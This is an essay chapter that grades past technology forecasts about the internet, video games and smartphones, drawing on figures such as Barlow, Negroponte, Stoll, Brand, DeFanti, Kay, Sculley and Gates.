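
John Perry Barlow wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, ranched cattle in Wyoming and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He was an early user of the internet rather than a builder of it, but many technical enthusiasts took his writing as a statement of their own views. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet. Barlow replied the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

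Much of Barlow's declaration is about what governments ought to do, which data can't test. But he also made a factual claim, that governments had no means of enforcement that people online had reason to fear. Events favored this claim at first. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, although the law's opponents won through the institutions whose authority Barlow had rejected.

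The factual claim has since proved false. Data travels over cables and through companies that have offices, staff and bank accounts in particular countries, so a government can order an operator to block a site or cut off a region. China built a national filtering system while its online population grew past a billion. According to Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), there were 213 documented internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, predicted in the early 1990s that foreign governments would look "quite unapologetically" for ways to control the network once they understood its power.

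In *Being Digital*, Negroponte expected the nation-state to evaporate like a mothball, going straight from solid to gas. He was bolder than Barlow because he gave a date. In a 1997 speech in Brussels, he said that in twenty years, children used to finding out about other countries with the click of a mouse "are not going to know what nationalism is". By 2017, Britain had voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump had won the American presidency on the slogan "America First".

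Broader measures also count against the forecast that connecting people would make the world more democratic. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that uses thousands of experts to score countries' political systems, reported in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978. Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes similar ratings, reported the same year that global freedom had declined for the nineteenth consecutive year. The world became less democratic while billions of people came online, though these figures do not show that the internet caused the decline. The forecast would have looked better in 2005, because democracy had spread during the 1990s and Freedom House's run of declines had not yet begun.

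Licklider and Taylor had expected people to be happier online because they could choose their companions by common interest. The economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson made a better forecast in a 1997 paper on whether electronic communities would produce a global village or "cyberbalkans". They pointed out that people who prefer others like themselves could use the same freedom to avoid everyone else, so a better network might leave groups further apart.

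### The sceptics

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had managed computers at a national laboratory, tracked down a hacker there in 1986, and spent two decades online. In February 1995 he wrote a *Newsweek* essay against the enthusiasts, which Book and Frontani quote at length without naming him. He mocked Negroponte for thinking that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He asked why, if online business was the future, his local mall did more trade in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He said there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that no online database would replace the daily newspaper.

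Stoll's description of the internet was roughly true in February 1995, but he wrongly assumed it would stay true. Netscape, which made the leading browser, was releasing encryption for card payments that winter. American newspapers have since lost most of their print readers. In 2010 Stoll cheerfully admitted on Boing Boing that the essay was one of his most public mistakes.

He deserves more credit on other points. He complained that the internet was an ocean of unedited data, with no one to separate good information from bad. Search engines made information much easier to find without making it accurate. He also wrote that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher. That claim has held up far better than most of what the enthusiasts said about schools, although Book and Frontani end their chapter on the doubters by calling them simply wrong.

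Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building, and founded the networking company 3Com. In December 1995 he predicted in the trade paper *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. His many reasons included overloaded lines, security breaches and the lack of a good way to charge for traffic. Large outages followed, including one in August 1996 that cut off America Online's six million subscribers for 19 hours, but the internet as a whole kept working. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words, and at a conference in April 1997 he blended his column with some water and swallowed it.

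Metcalfe knew more about networks than almost anyone who disagreed with him, and other insiders had similar worries. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, feared that browsers with pictures would congest the network. The engineer who worried about spam thought it would bring the network "to its collective knees". They were right that demand would outgrow the existing network, but they gave too little weight to operators' ability to add capacity and filters. People who understand a system well may overestimate the chance of failure because they can see exactly how it could happen.

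### The dot-com crash

Between 1995 and 2000 investors put large sums into internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index that includes many technology companies, closed at a peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. On 9 October 2002 it closed at 1,114.11, a fall of 78%. It did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015, and adjusted for inflation the recovery took about three years longer.

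The online share of retail sales nearly doubled while the index was falling, from 0.8% in the first quarter of 2000 to 1.5% in the last quarter of 2002, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. An investor who bought the index at its peak because they expected the internet to change commerce was right about commerce but still had made no gain in 2014.

Predicting which companies would succeed was harder still. Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after going public, and the grocery service Webvan went bankrupt in 2001. Other firms later built large businesses delivering pet food and groceries. Amazon lost more than 90% of its market value and took about ten years to regain its 1999 high. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that ran the internet and was profitable in most years, did not pass its 2000 peak share price until December 2025.

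Book and Frontani report that Netscape had 1.1 million users and $17 million in revenue within ten months of releasing its browser. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen said at the time that no single company would control the internet. Netscape lost its market to Microsoft within a few years, and America Online bought the company in 1999.

Book and Frontani credit one forecaster with predicting the boom and bust. In the sentence they quote, the forecaster predicted only that the novelty of many commercial sites would soon fade and that real competition for visitors would then begin. This was sensible, but it was not a prediction of a crash. People who did warn about share prices got the timing wrong. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and the Nasdaq almost quadrupled before it fell.

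### Experts forecast 2020

In four rounds between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked experts what digital life would be like in 2020. The experts came from technology companies, governments, think tanks and universities. They chose whether to take part, so they do not represent any wider group. In 2020 Elon University revisited eight of the topics to test the forecasts.

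| Forecast for 2020 | Asked | Experts' view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use has made people more intelligent | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Disputed |
| The internet has greatly increased social tolerance | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | No general increase |
| Technology firms must protect users from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Did not happen as described |
| English has displaced some other languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Did not happen, though 61% of websites used English |
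| Virtual and augmented reality are part of ordinary life and work | 2005–06 and 2007–08 | 56% and 55% agreed | Did not happen |
| Work and personal time have merged, "and that's OK" | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Happened for many office workers, not always happily |
| Anyone anywhere can get very cheap mobile access | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Partly, with high prices in the poorest countries |
| Institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 2005–06 | 72% agreed | Slow and incomplete |

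The two scenarios that most experts rejected did not happen. Of the six that most accepted, none came fully true, and the two with the largest majorities, on intelligence and on institutions, were among the most hopeful. Eight topics are too few to establish a pattern, especially since Elon picked them from a longer list. The percentages show what share of experts agreed, not how confident each was, so they cannot be used to measure calibration.

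Many of the people Elon interviewed again had been right the first time, so the interviews make the experts look more accurate than the votes do. David Clark, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the history of network forecasts, had expected local languages to flourish online. He said in 2020 that it was easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese to learn English. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had forecast in 2007–08 that the internet would strengthen extremes and shrink the middle. She was surprised only by how far this spread into life offline.

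In 2009 Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, argued in *The Atlantic* that the internet was making people better at solving new problems. In 2020 he said that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. He and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a way to get information, but most people turned out to want it for interacting with one another. They had also assumed that it was good for marginalised groups to find each other, forgetting that some groups are marginal because they are harmful.

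Roberts had made a similar mistake in 1967 when he listed messages among the minor uses of a scientific network. Negroponte made a version of it too in his best-known successful forecast, the "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble for each reader. Tolomia, in *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were*, treats this as a description of today's social media feeds. Those feeds are personalised, but Negroponte imagined software that would work for the reader. Most feeds belong to companies that sell advertising and choose material that will keep people looking, and other users write much of that material.

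### Verdict

Most people in the world now use the internet, and technical enthusiasts forecast its adoption well. Cerf's forecast for 1999 was almost exactly right, and Negroponte expected the first billion users five years too early. Enthusiasts also predicted many of its uses, including shopping, banking, personalised news and free access in libraries, although Chalk expected online shopping about twelve years too early. Few foresaw how much the network would depend on advertising and on people talking to each other. Enthusiasts predicted its social effects badly. Schools went online but did not improve much, and governments learned to control the network. Negroponte named a year by which children would not know what nationalism was, but nationalism was stronger by then.

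## Video games

Programmers had video games about ten years before the public did. In 1961 Steve Russell, Martin Graetz and Wayne Wiitanen thought up *Spacewar!* for MIT's new PDP-1 computer, and Russell wrote the first version. Graetz and two others made large improvements the next spring, according to the Computer History Museum's *PDP-1 computer and Spacewar*. Two players steered spaceships around a star and fired torpedoes at each other. A player in trouble could jump into hyperspace and reappear at a random spot, but the ship might explode as it reappeared, and after four jumps the odds of surviving were even.

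Graetz (1981) recalled in *The Origin of Spacewar* that copies of Spacewar were turning up all over the country by the summer of 1962. They went to computer laboratories, since hardly anyone else had a computer with a screen. *Space Odyssey*, a study of how the game spread between those laboratories, describes it as an entertaining demonstration that its makers never meant to mass-produce. The makers don't seem to have forecast a games industry.

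### What Brand saw in the game

Stewart Brand (1972) wrote in *Spacewar*, an article for *Rolling Stone*, that "computers are coming to the people." Brand had a biology degree and had edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools that was popular in the counterculture, so he was more a reporter on technical enthusiasts than one himself. That October he had held a *Spacewar!* tournament at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory.

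Brand's reasoning resembled Dixon's argument about weekends, but came four decades earlier. Only rich institutions could afford computers, and they used them for bookkeeping and control, so official uses showed what institutions wanted. But on any night hundreds of technicians were playing *Spacewar!* on their employers' machines. Nobody had planned this, and Alan Kay, a researcher at Xerox, told Brand that the game sprang up wherever someone connected a screen to a computer. Brand thought that what people did with computers when left alone was the best available clue to how everyone would use them.

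He called the game "a flawless crystal ball of things to come" and listed eight of its features. Two of them, that it was delightful and that it served human interests, are too vague to score. Five were good predictions about personal computers: they would respond immediately, show moving pictures, work best as separate machines, play games and let people communicate with each other. Licklider and Taylor had been wrong about separate machines four years earlier, and Roberts had dismissed messages as a reason to build the ARPAnet.

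*Spacewar!* encouraged its users to write new programs. Players at other laboratories had added space mines, invisible ships and a view from the cockpit. Brand concluded that when everyone had a computer, "the hackers take over." But his evidence came from people who programmed for a living or wanted to, and most computer users have never written a program.

Brand also reported other ways people used the machines after hours. One man wrote a program to divide his commune's food and utility bills, which cut the job from many hours a month to about half an hour. It was similar in purpose to the spreadsheet that would sell the Apple II seven years later. Others wrote term papers or printed letters to Congress. Brand thought nobody yet had any idea how the public would use computers, "except for obvious applications in the schools", but forecasts of computer use turned out to be least accurate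 for schools.

His passing predictions about the ARPAnet have held up well. After seeing a news service on the network, he predicted the end of newspapers in their existing form. He predicted the same for record shops, because the network could carry music without loss of quality. He gave no dates, and more than thirty years passed before either business was in serious trouble.

### The crash of 1983

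Atari released *Pong*, an electronic table tennis game for bars and arcades, within weeks of Brand's article. In 1982 Americans spent about $3 billion on home video games. Sales fell to $2 billion in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), and to $100 million in 1985, according to *Video Games Revive and Makers Hope This Time the Fad Will Last* (Tannenbaum, 1988), which was 97% less than in 1982. Anyone who applied the ten-year rule to Brand's article would have found it right in 1982, but three years later the industry had almost disappeared.

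Atari's own managers did not foresee the downturn. *VCS Market 'Healthy as Hell' According to Atari Exec* (1983), a news item from that July, reports a press conference at which David Ruckert, the company's head of consumer marketing, said he expected one American household in ten to buy Atari's main console within the next year. By October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out*, Atari had lost more than $500 million that year and many arcades had closed. The newspaper did not expect games to disappear completely, but it thought young people were bored with them and welcomed the fact that a few were taking up chess.

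The trouble was mostly oversupply. Any company could make cartridges for Atari's console, and after the first few independent publishers got rich, dozens of inexperienced ones followed. About 100 Atari games were on sale in June 1982, and more than 400 by December. A Goldman Sachs analyst estimated that demand had risen by 100% in a year while output had risen by 175%. When shops tried to return unsold games, many publishers had no money to refund them. The shops then cut the price of $35 cartridges to $5, and customers bought those instead of better games at full price. Players had no reason to complain at first, and the Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash?* describes 1983 as a paradise for them.

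An observer in 1984 had good reasons to think the enthusiasts were wrong. Atari's owner broke up the company that summer and sold the home business. Home computers, which were expected to replace consoles, were also heading into a slump. Toy fads often ended like this, and a boom in home versions of *Pong* had collapsed in 1977. Enthusiasts who remained optimistic made forecasts that soon looked foolish. Thomas DeFanti, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago who worked on graphics for games, knew much more about the technology than about the market. In *The Mass Impact of Videogame Technology* (1984), he acknowledged that several manufacturers had just failed but still expected 1984 and 1985 to be "quite exciting for investors".

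Most of the evidence against the sceptic was abroad. Nintendo launched a console in Japan in July 1983, and within three years 19% of Japanese homes had one. The company brought it to the United States in 1985 with a chip that blocked unlicensed cartridges, and it limited most outside publishers to five games a year. American video game sales recovered to $430 million in 1986 and $1.1 billion in 1987. Even so, many of the retailers Tannenbaum interviewed doubted that the new boom would match the old one, and most of the experts in the Los Angeles Times expected sales to peak at under $3 billion in 1989. Sales passed $3 billion that year and kept growing.

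### How large the industry became

The research firm Newzoo estimates that people spent $201.6 billion on video games in 2025, more than half of it on phone and tablet games, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Global Games revenue surpasses $200bn for the first time, mobile generates $113bn*. In August 2026, Newzoo forecast $213.9 billion for that year, according to GamesBeat's *Global players could reach 4 billion by 2029*. Game Industry Library's *Weekly Gaming Reports Recap* (2026) gives a projection of 3.7 billion players.

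Such totals depend heavily on what is counted. Newzoo's *2026 PC & Console Gaming Report* (2026) includes consumer spending on games, subscriptions and in-game purchases, but excludes consoles, advertising, taxes and second-hand sales. An estimate in Game Industry Library puts 2025 at $263.7 billion, nearly a third higher. Newzoo's *Global Games Market Report* explains that the player numbers come mainly from a consumer survey. They include casual players as well as people who play every night.

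Even so, games are a much bigger business than cinema or recorded music. Cinemas around the world took roughly $30 billion in 2024, and the record industry's trade body, IFPI, put recorded music at $29.6 billion. Newzoo's figures put spending on games that year at about three times the two combined. This comparison overstates the lead of games because it leaves out concerts and home viewing of films. DeFanti made a similar comparison decades earlier, when the crash was already under way. He calculated that arcade and home games together earned three times as much as Hollywood and three times as much as the record business, although he admitted that estimates for arcades ranged from $5 billion to $12 billion.

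### What games did for schools

DeFanti thought games had a bright future in education because children liked them, families were buying home computers, and a teacher shortage was coming. He estimated that it took a year or two to "train a computer" for a subject but five years to produce a teacher. He asked everyone he interviewed in the arcade business what their technology meant for education, and none of them had an answer.

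Early evidence on ordinary games was discouraging. In an article that the *Wall Street Journal* ran beside Tannenbaum's, Carrie Dolan described a 1983 study of more than 500 schoolchildren, in which Debra Lieberman of Indiana University found that those who played more had lower reading scores. But the heavy players also watched a lot of television and didn't enjoy reading, so games may not have been the cause.

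Games designed for teaching do better. Douglas Clark, Emily Tanner-Smith and Stephen Killingsworth pooled the results of many experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. In the 57 studies that compared a digital game with another form of teaching, for students from primary school to university, the game groups learned more by 0.33 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.19 to 0.48. That gain would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

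That is a useful gain, but it comes from studies in which researchers chose the game, the comparison lesson and often the test. A game can look good because the comparison lesson was dull, or because the test covered exactly what the game had drilled. The average is also limited evidence of what happens when a school buys a game and leaves the teacher to fit it into lessons.

Pieter Wouters and colleagues reached a similar figure, 0.29, in a 2013 meta-analysis of serious games. They also tested the usual explanation, that children learn more from games because games motivate them, but the difference in motivation between games and ordinary lessons, 0.26, was not statistically significant. Games worked better when teachers combined them with other instruction and when pupils played over several sessions. This makes them a decent supplement to teaching, but enthusiasts had expected much more.

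### McGonigal's larger claim

In *Reality Is Broken* (2011), the American game designer Jane McGonigal argued that people play so much because games meet needs that ordinary life often leaves unmet. A good game sets a clear goal and a task just within the player's ability, shows progress at once, and often makes the player part of a team working on something that feels important. She thought most jobs and schools do this badly. She urged designers to build the same qualities into work, education and politics, and to direct players to real problems, rather than urging people to play less.

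In a talk the year before, when people were playing online games for about 3 billion hours a week, McGonigal said that solving problems such as hunger, poverty and climate change would take at least 21 billion hours a week by the end of the next decade. Today's 3.7 billion players would reach that total by averaging less than six hours a week, so the world may well have met her target, at least if every kind of game counts. There is no sign that this has helped with hunger or the climate. But her claim depended on designers making games about these problems that very large numbers of people would want to play, and that mostly didn't happen.

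One of her examples, the University of Washington game *Foldit*, did very well. It asks players to fold a protein into its most stable shape. In 2011 its players worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus in three weeks, after specialists had failed for more than ten years. But the problem suited a game unusually well, because the computer could score every attempt immediately. It's hard to see how a game about poverty could be scored. Software has since overtaken human players at predicting most protein structures.

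Companies adopted a more limited version of McGonigal's idea. Language courses and exercise apps now award points and count how many days in a row a customer has used them. These features keep some people practising, but they have not brought about anything close to the change in public life that she described.

### The chips

Hardly anyone forecast that video games would fund the development of faster graphics chips, which may be their most important effect. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer must repeat the same few calculations for millions of points on the screen, many times a second. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very fast, while a graphics chip has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that work side by side. Players kept paying for better pictures, which gave companies such as Nvidia, founded in 1993, the money to design a faster chip every year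 or two.

Training a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also consists largely of simple calculations that a chip can do simultaneously. In 2007 Nvidia released tools that let programmers use its chips for work other than graphics. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network to recognise photographs in about a week, using two of Nvidia's gaming cards. In that year's main image-recognition contest, their program's five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Other researchers soon switched to the same method and chips. Gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in the financial year that ended in January 2022, but its data-centre business has since become far larger.

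DeFanti's forecast was partly right. He wrote that the money in games was "mercilessly pushing the state of the art in hardware" and speeding up the design of custom chips, and he expected the rest of computing to benefit. But he was thinking of better graphics on home and office computers rather than neural networks. Someone would probably have built chips for neural networks without the games market, but they would have needed other customers to pay for the first twenty years of development.

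### Forecasts of gaming in 2020

Shorter-term forecasts by people close to the industry were often wrong in detail. PC Gamer's *What people in 2010 thought gaming would be like in 2020* (2019) reviewed a batch of them and graded most as failures. One analyst had said it was "safe to say" that all big-budget games in 2020 would be made for 3D screens, but buyers lost interest in the screens within a few years. Several websites thought that Kinect, a Microsoft camera that let players control games by moving their bodies, would be revolutionary. It sold well for a while, and then Microsoft dropped it. The magazine gave its best mark to the film director Steven Spielberg for expecting virtual reality headsets to return, which they did, though not as the main way to play.

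The game developer Denis Dyack was more careful about dates. In 2009 he believed that streaming, in which a distant computer runs the game and sends the pictures to the player, would change everything, but that it might take 20 years and go horribly the first time. OnLive, the service that had prompted the excitement, failed. Google's streaming service, Stadia, opened in 2019 and closed in early 2023, and most people still run games on their own devices.

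Most of these forecasters focused on new equipment, but the larger changes of the decade were that people played on phones and increasingly paid through small purchases inside games that were free to start. One entrant in a 2009 writing contest did foresee that players would be able to move from phone to computer without having to stop a popular game. DeFanti had also done better when he wrote about what players might do together. He described leagues of players in team shirts with spectators watching every screen, which fairly describes professional gaming thirty years later. At a time when the industry doubted that customers wanted to be creative, he also wondered whether players might one day build part of a game's world themselves, as they now do in *Minecraft* and *Roblox*.

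### Verdict

Enthusiasts built video games as soon as they had a computer with a screen, and they were right that other people would want to play. Brand gave no date. The ten-year rule implies 1982, but a Pew survey first found that most American adults played in 2008, and the world's 3.7 billion players are still slightly less than half of humanity. Brand correctly predicted that people would use computers to play and communicate, but they did not all become programmers as he expected. The social forecasts did poorly. Educational games produce modest gains in experiments but have not changed schools much, and McGonigal's hope for public life is supported by a few successes like *Foldit*. The graphics chips mattered more than any of this, and DeFanti came closest to predicting them but did not guess what they would be used for.

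## Smartphones and earlier pocket computers

*Spacewar!* also appears in an early forecast of the portable computer by Alan Kay, the Xerox researcher who had talked to Brand about the game. *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (Kay, 1972) describes two nine-year-olds lying on the grass and playing it on a pair of linked machines called Dynabooks. One finds the game too easy and rewrites the program so that the sun's gravity pulls on the ships. Over the next 35 years, several companies tried to sell something like the Dynabook.

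### Two forecasts from Xerox

The Dynabook would be no larger than a notebook, weigh under four pounds and cost $500, about as much as a colour television. Kay suggested leaving out the keyboard and drawing one on the screen, with four gauges under the corners to detect where a finger pressed. He told readers to treat the paper as science fiction, but he thought falling sizes and prices almost guaranteed that many of its ideas would be realised in the near future.

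Kay acknowledged the weak points, which he called handwaves. Nobody yet made a low-power flat screen, and he had not tested how much a machine with so little memory could do by itself. The price was also a guess. At the price of the best memory chip then announced, the memory alone would have cost about $460, so he assumed a chip that held twice as much for the same money. That brought the electronics down to $294, leaving $206 for the screen, battery, tape drive and case.

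Memory chips soon exceeded Kay's assumption, but the screen took decades. Apple's first iPad, in 2010, weighed a pound and a half, cost $499 and had a screen close to the one he had specified. Kay named no year, but the ten-year rule implies 1982, so his timing was off by 28 years. This slightly overstates the error, because $500 in 1972 was worth about $2,600 by 2010. Allowing for inflation, light laptops came within his budget in the late 1990s. Neither the iPad nor the laptops got ordinary children writing their own programs, which was what Kay cared about most.

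Mark Weiser, who worked at the same Xerox laboratory, argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that a portable personal computer was the wrong goal. He called machines like the Dynabook "only a transitional step". He wanted computers to disappear into the room, as electric motors had disappeared into cars. An office would contain hundreds of them, some the size of a sticky note, some the size of a sheet of paper and a few the size of a blackboard, and people would pick up whichever one was nearest. Weiser wrote that a pad someone had to carry from place to place would be a failure.

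He expected this to become the main way of using computers within 20 years, by 2011. That year, about a third of American adults had a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center, and they carried it everywhere. Small computers have since become common in homes, in speakers, thermostats and doorbells, but people often control them from their phones.

Weiser did better on components. He forecast a processor that could carry out a billion instructions a second by the end of the decade, and Intel was selling one in 2000. He also expected a small battery to run a good screen for several days of continuous use, which ordinary phones still can't do. He worried that a mobile device would need separate connections for short range, long range and high speed, and that nobody had invented a single connection that did all three. Phone makers never solved this problem and instead put several radios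 in each phone.

### Apple's Newton

John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, gave the pocket computer its first big sales pitch at a trade show in January 1992. He described a "personal digital assistant" and forecast a trillion-dollar market by the next decade, according to Engadget's *Time Machines* (2013). By May the forecast had risen to $3.5 trillion. The Seattle Times' *Let Newton Assist You, Says Apple* (1992) describes the first showing of the Newton, which would turn the handwritten note "lunch Janet Thursday" into an appointment. Apple had no fully working prototype, so it ran the software on a larger computer. Larry Tesler, who led the project's engineers, said no more inventing was needed.

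Others in the industry soon calculated what such a device would cost. O'Connor (1992), in *Personal Digital Assistants on Hold*, reported that the parts for a full-featured device would cost more than $900, which implied a retail price of about $2,200. Popular consumer electronics sold for between $100 and $400. When Hewlett-Packard showed a model of such a device to a group of consumers in 1989, people who had been nodding off jumped up, but they said they would pay only up to $100.

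By that autumn Sculley doubted that there was a consumer market in the near term, and some analysts did not expect one until the start of the next century. Howard Elias, whose company, Tandy, was building a rival, told O'Connor that the industry could do everything people were promising, "Just not in 1993 and not for $500." This was one of the best forecasts anyone made about pocket computers.

Apple left out features to get the Newton MessagePad's price down to $699, and began selling it in August 1993. It sold 50,000 in about ten weeks, and then sales stalled. The machine often misread handwriting, and the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked it for reading "catching on" as "egg freckles". MacRumors' *Apple Discontinued the Newton 25 Years Ago Today* (2023) credits a 1996 update with much better recognition, but by then people already ridiculed the Newton. Apple dropped it in February 1998.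 MacRumors estimates total sales at 200,000, and Cult of Mac estimates 150,000 to 300,000.

Sculley later told the BBC that the Newton was "probably 15 years too early", according to SFBay (2012). Fifteen years after his 1992 speech was 2007, the year the iPhone came out. But he had promised a product for ordinary consumers, and smartphones did not reach half of American adults until 2013, so about 20 years is a fairer estimate of his error. Engadget connects his departure from Apple with the Newton's failure, but he lost the chief executive's job two months before the Newton went on sale.

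Sculley's choice of processor turned out better than the Newton itself. Apple had helped to found the chip designer ARM in 1990, partly to get a processor that would not drain the Newton's batteries, and later recovered some of its money by selling its ARM shares for hundreds of millions of dollars.

### General Magic

In 1989 Marc Porat, who worked at Apple, sketched a thin glass rectangle with a touchscreen and no buttons. Its owner would use it to make calls, send messages, watch films, buy plane tickets and download new programs. *The iPhone That Never Was*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist David Epstein, describes how Porat left Apple in 1990 to found General Magic with Bill Atkinson and Andy Hertzfeld, who had written much of the Macintosh's software. Sony, Motorola, AT&T and more than a dozen other companies joined them. In its founding statement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's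 *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*, General Magic promised small devices that would "change the way people live and communicate."

The first devices appeared in 1994. Sony's had to be plugged into a telephone line. Motorola's, the Envoy, had a radio, but it weighed 1.7 pounds, had no backlight and cost $1,500. Its built-in modem handled 4,800 bits a second, so a small photograph of 100 kilobytes would take nearly three minutes to arrive. Data charges could reach $400 a month or more, according to IEEE Spectrum. Epstein reports that the first General Magic device sold 3,000 units in six months, many of them to the staff's friends and families.

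Epstein blames the failure on too much money and freedom. The engineers built almost everything from scratch and resisted having managers, and Hertzfeld admitted to animating a flipping coin for the game room when a deadline was close. They had only a vague idea of the customer, whom they called Joe Six-pack. They also planned a private network for messages and shopping just as the web was making private networks obsolete. This is a convincing account of a badly run company, but better managers could at best have made the failure smaller, because they could not have given Motorola a fast, cheap radio network in 1994.

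General Magic sold shares to the public in February 1995, and the price doubled on the first day. A year later it was down 85%. General Magic's *Form 10-Q* (2002) shows total losses of $351.5 million since its founding, some of them from a later voice software business. Tony Fadell, who was a young engineer there, told the Academy of Achievement that over a billion dollars went into the company. Its accounts don't support a figure that high, although its partners also spent their own money. The company closed in September 2002.

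The staff did much better than the shareholders. Fadell later led the iPod's engineering and helped create the iPhone. Andy Rubin, another former employee, co-founded Android.

### Gates's wallet PC

Bill Gates described a pocket computer, the "wallet PC", in *The Road Ahead* (1995). According to an extract in The Seattle Times (1995), it would show messages and schedules, send email and faxes, play games, store thousands of photographs and hold digital money. In passages collected by Elon University, Gates adds cameras, satellite positioning, a panic button and heart-rate sensors. He also expected it to give spoken directions, show traffic on maps and let a parent send five dollars to a child's wallet PC.

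Nearly all of this came true, apart from the faxes. Gates was about right even on price, predicting that a sophisticated model might cost $1,000 or more. But Quartz points out that he made a large mistake in expecting telephones to keep looking much as they did then.

In *Pcs May Be The Wallets Of The Future*, a 1996 newspaper column, Gates also predicted that the wallet PC would become popular "by early next decade". If that means about 2002, and "popular" means owned by half of American adults, he was eleven years too early. The forecast was good and fairly close, and Gates ran the company best placed to act on it.

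Microsoft did act, releasing software for pocket computers in 1996 and for phones a few years later, but it designed the software as a miniature Windows, with small menus and a stylus. In 2014 it bought Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion, and it wrote off $7.6 billion the next year. GeekWire calls the wallet PC the most bittersweet prediction in the book. Gates said in 2019 that his greatest mistake was letting Google's Android take the place Microsoft could have had.

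### What Palm left out and Apple put in

Jeff Hawkins, who had written the software for one of the Newton's failed rivals, concluded that people wanted something smaller and cheaper that did less. His Palm Pilot (1996) kept a calendar, addresses and notes, and copied them to a desktop computer at the press of a button. Users had to learn a simplified alphabet, which took perhaps half an hour, because the Pilot couldn't read ordinary handwriting. It cost $299, within the range O'Connor had given for popular electronics, and ran for weeks on two small batteries. Palm sold about a million in 18 months.

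| Machine | Year | Price | Weight | Connection on the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabook (proposed) | 1972 | $500 | under 4 lb | None |
| Newton MessagePad | 1993 | $699 | about 1 lb | Infrared over a few feet, wireless messaging as an extra |
| Motorola Envoy | 1994 | $1,500 | 1.7 lb | Slow radio network |
| Palm Pilot | 1996 | $299 | about 6 oz | None |
| iPhone | 2007 | $499 with a contract | about 5 oz | Phone network and Wi-Fi |

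By 2007 Apple could use components and networks that General Magic had lacked. Phone makers had driven down the price of colour screens, rechargeable batteries and low-power processors, and carriers had built digital networks across most of the rich world. AT&T's cheapest iPhone plan cost about $60 a month and included unlimited data.

Even so, the iPhone started slowly. MacRumors (2017) reports that it worked only on AT&T's network and had no app store, and that Apple soon cut the price to help sales. Fadell called the first year's business model "a disaster". Ten years later, Apple had sold more than a billion iPhones. Palm had the right idea early and lasted long enough to sell its own phones, but Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2010 and stopped making its devices the next year.

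### Successful products that technical users dismissed

The smartphone came from a large company, as Dixon conceded, but technical enthusiasts could still have recognised it early. Their reactions to three products of the time suggest that many did not.

Slashdot was a site where programmers discussed technology news. On 23 October 2001 its founder, Rob Malda, posted the announcement of Apple's iPod music player and added, "No wireless. Less space than a nomad. Lame." Creative's Nomad Jukebox held slightly more music, but it was the size of a portable CD player and took minutes to copy an album that the iPod copied in about ten seconds. Readers who complained that the iPod cost $399 and worked only with a Mac had a better case, because sales took off only after Apple made it work with Windows, and Apple eventually sold more than 400 million.

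People who typed on BlackBerry and Palm phones similarly objected to the iPhone's lack of physical keys. Seth Porges predicted on TechCrunch in June 2007 that the iPhone would fail, and compared its keyboard to a rotary dial. Research later that year by the firm User Centric partly supported his complaint about typing. It found that iPhone owners typed as fast as owners of keyboard phones but made more than twice as many errors. Buyers put up with the errors because a phone without keys had room for a screen large enough to read a web page or a map.

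Many engineers recognised the iPhone's importance at once. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Apple's iPhone forced Google's Android team to 'start over'*, quotes Chris DeSalvo, who was working on Google's phone software when Apple announced the iPhone. He wanted one immediately, but realised that his team would have to start again. Technical users were also right to complain that the first iPhone wouldn't run third-party programs. Some broke its protections within weeks to install their own, and Apple opened its App Store a year later.

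The third product was Dropbox, which keeps the same files on all of a person's computers. Drew Houston showed it on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in April 2007. One reader, BrandonM, replied that Linux users could already build such a system "quite trivially" by renting space on a file server, making it appear as a folder and adding a program that tracked old versions. He doubted that Dropbox would replace USB sticks or make money. Houston had asked for comments on his application to Y Combinator, a firm that funds new companies, and BrandonM was listing objections Houston might meet, so it is unfair that people now quote his reply as a classic piece of arrogance. After Houston answered, BrandonM agreed that Dropbox would be easy for Windows users to install and wished him luck. When Dropbox sold shares to the public in 2018, it had over 500 million registered users, of whom about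 11 million paid.

The critics had most of their facts right, but they compared each product feature by feature with what a skilled user already had, and ignored the time it takes to acquire that skill. BrandonM's system took him an evening to set up, but it would have taken a dentist a week, or more likely she would have kept emailing files to herself. Size, speed and ease of installation hardly appear on a list of features, yet they decided whether most people would use these products at all.

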